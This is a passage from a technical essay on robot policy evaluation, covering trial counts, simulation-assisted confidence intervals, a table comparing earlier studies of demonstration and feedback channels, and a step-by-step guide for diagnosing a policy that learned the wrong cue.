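Speed can mislead in a similar way. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compares how long policies take to succeed, and accounts for how often they never do. This comparison distinguished some policies from each other with 25 to 30 trials per object, whereas the paper's paired test of success rates would need 600 to 1,500 pairs to detect a 5-point difference. But a policy cloned from slow joystick demonstrations may differ in speed from one cloned from hand guidance even if both learned the same goal.

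Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 simulated trials per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to produce valid confidence intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones. According to Abuelsamen, pairing real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the outcomes of the two are closely correlated, but gives no reduction if they are almost unrelated.

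Common practice falls well short of this guidance. Of the 89 papers on dexterous robot hands in Abuelsamen's survey that reported real-robot experiments, 19 didn't state the number of trials. Among those that stated the number of trials for each condition, the most common number was ten. Arkhangelskiy examined 13 papers that followed standard practice in evaluating VLAs, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

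### What earlier comparisons held fixed

| Study and channels | Held fixed | Varied along with the channel | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: three devices | Demonstrator, practice, number of demonstrations, starting positions, learner | Time per demonstration, replay of hand-guided motion | Half of the 20 trials, not reported separately |
| Ma and colleagues: video and robot data | Hours, model, later robot training | Variety, number of movements, origin of action labels | 25 unseen tasks, prediction error only |
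| *HumanEgo*, bread task: video and remote control | Minutes, learner | Object positions, origin of action labels, possibly number of demonstrations | Random bread positions only |
| Bıyık and colleagues: demonstrations with and without comparisons | People, robot, task | Number of demonstrations, use of a difficult keyboard control | Obstacle closer than in training |
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*: six simulated types | Amount of feedback, environments | Whether feedback came from the true reward or an expert policy | No |
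| Larian and colleagues: four simulated types | Number of pieces of feedback, environment | Information per piece | New layouts, but not for each type separately |
| Bansal and colleagues: ratings and comparisons | Answers, AI judge | Human judges, number of ties | New instructions only |
| Tripathi and colleagues: scores and comparisons | Answers, AI judges | Judging prompt, number of ties, use of both answer orders | No policy trained |
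| Chu and colleagues: examples and reinforcement learning | Starting model, tasks | Training method, source of answers, feedback from a checker | Changed rules |

None of these studies both had the same people teach one goal through several channels and then tested which of two coinciding cues the learner picked up.

### Tracing an error that has already happened

An engineer with a faulty robot may not have time for 800 trials, so the steps below start with checks that need no new training data.

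1. Repeat some scenes in which the robot used to succeed. If it now fails there too, the surroundings or equipment may have changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw a shirt-folding policy go from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8 after someone reorganised the laboratory.
2. Repeat the failing scene and record whether the robot does the wrong thing skilfully or simply fails. If it simply fails, check the sensors, the movements and any missing force data before looking for a misunderstood goal.
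3. If it does the wrong thing skilfully, change only the suspected cue. For a robot, this might mean moving a cup. For a language model, it might mean asking the same question without the user's opinion. If the behaviour follows the cue, the cue is at least part of the cause.
4. Search the training data for cases in which the cue and the intended goal came apart. If there are none, add some through the same channel and retrain. If this fixes the error, the cause was coverage. If the channel can't express the difference, use another one, such as a comparison between two kinds of mistake that never appear in good demonstrations.
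5. If the data already contains such cases, ask the teachers whether the recorded actions or answers match what they meant. If they don't, change the device, the display or the question before collecting more data.
6. If the guidance was right, retrain on the same data with a different random seed, then with a different model or training method. If the error comes and goes between seeds, the data probably favours the intended goal only weakly. Adding examples that separate the goal from the cue is then safer than keeping the run that happened to work.
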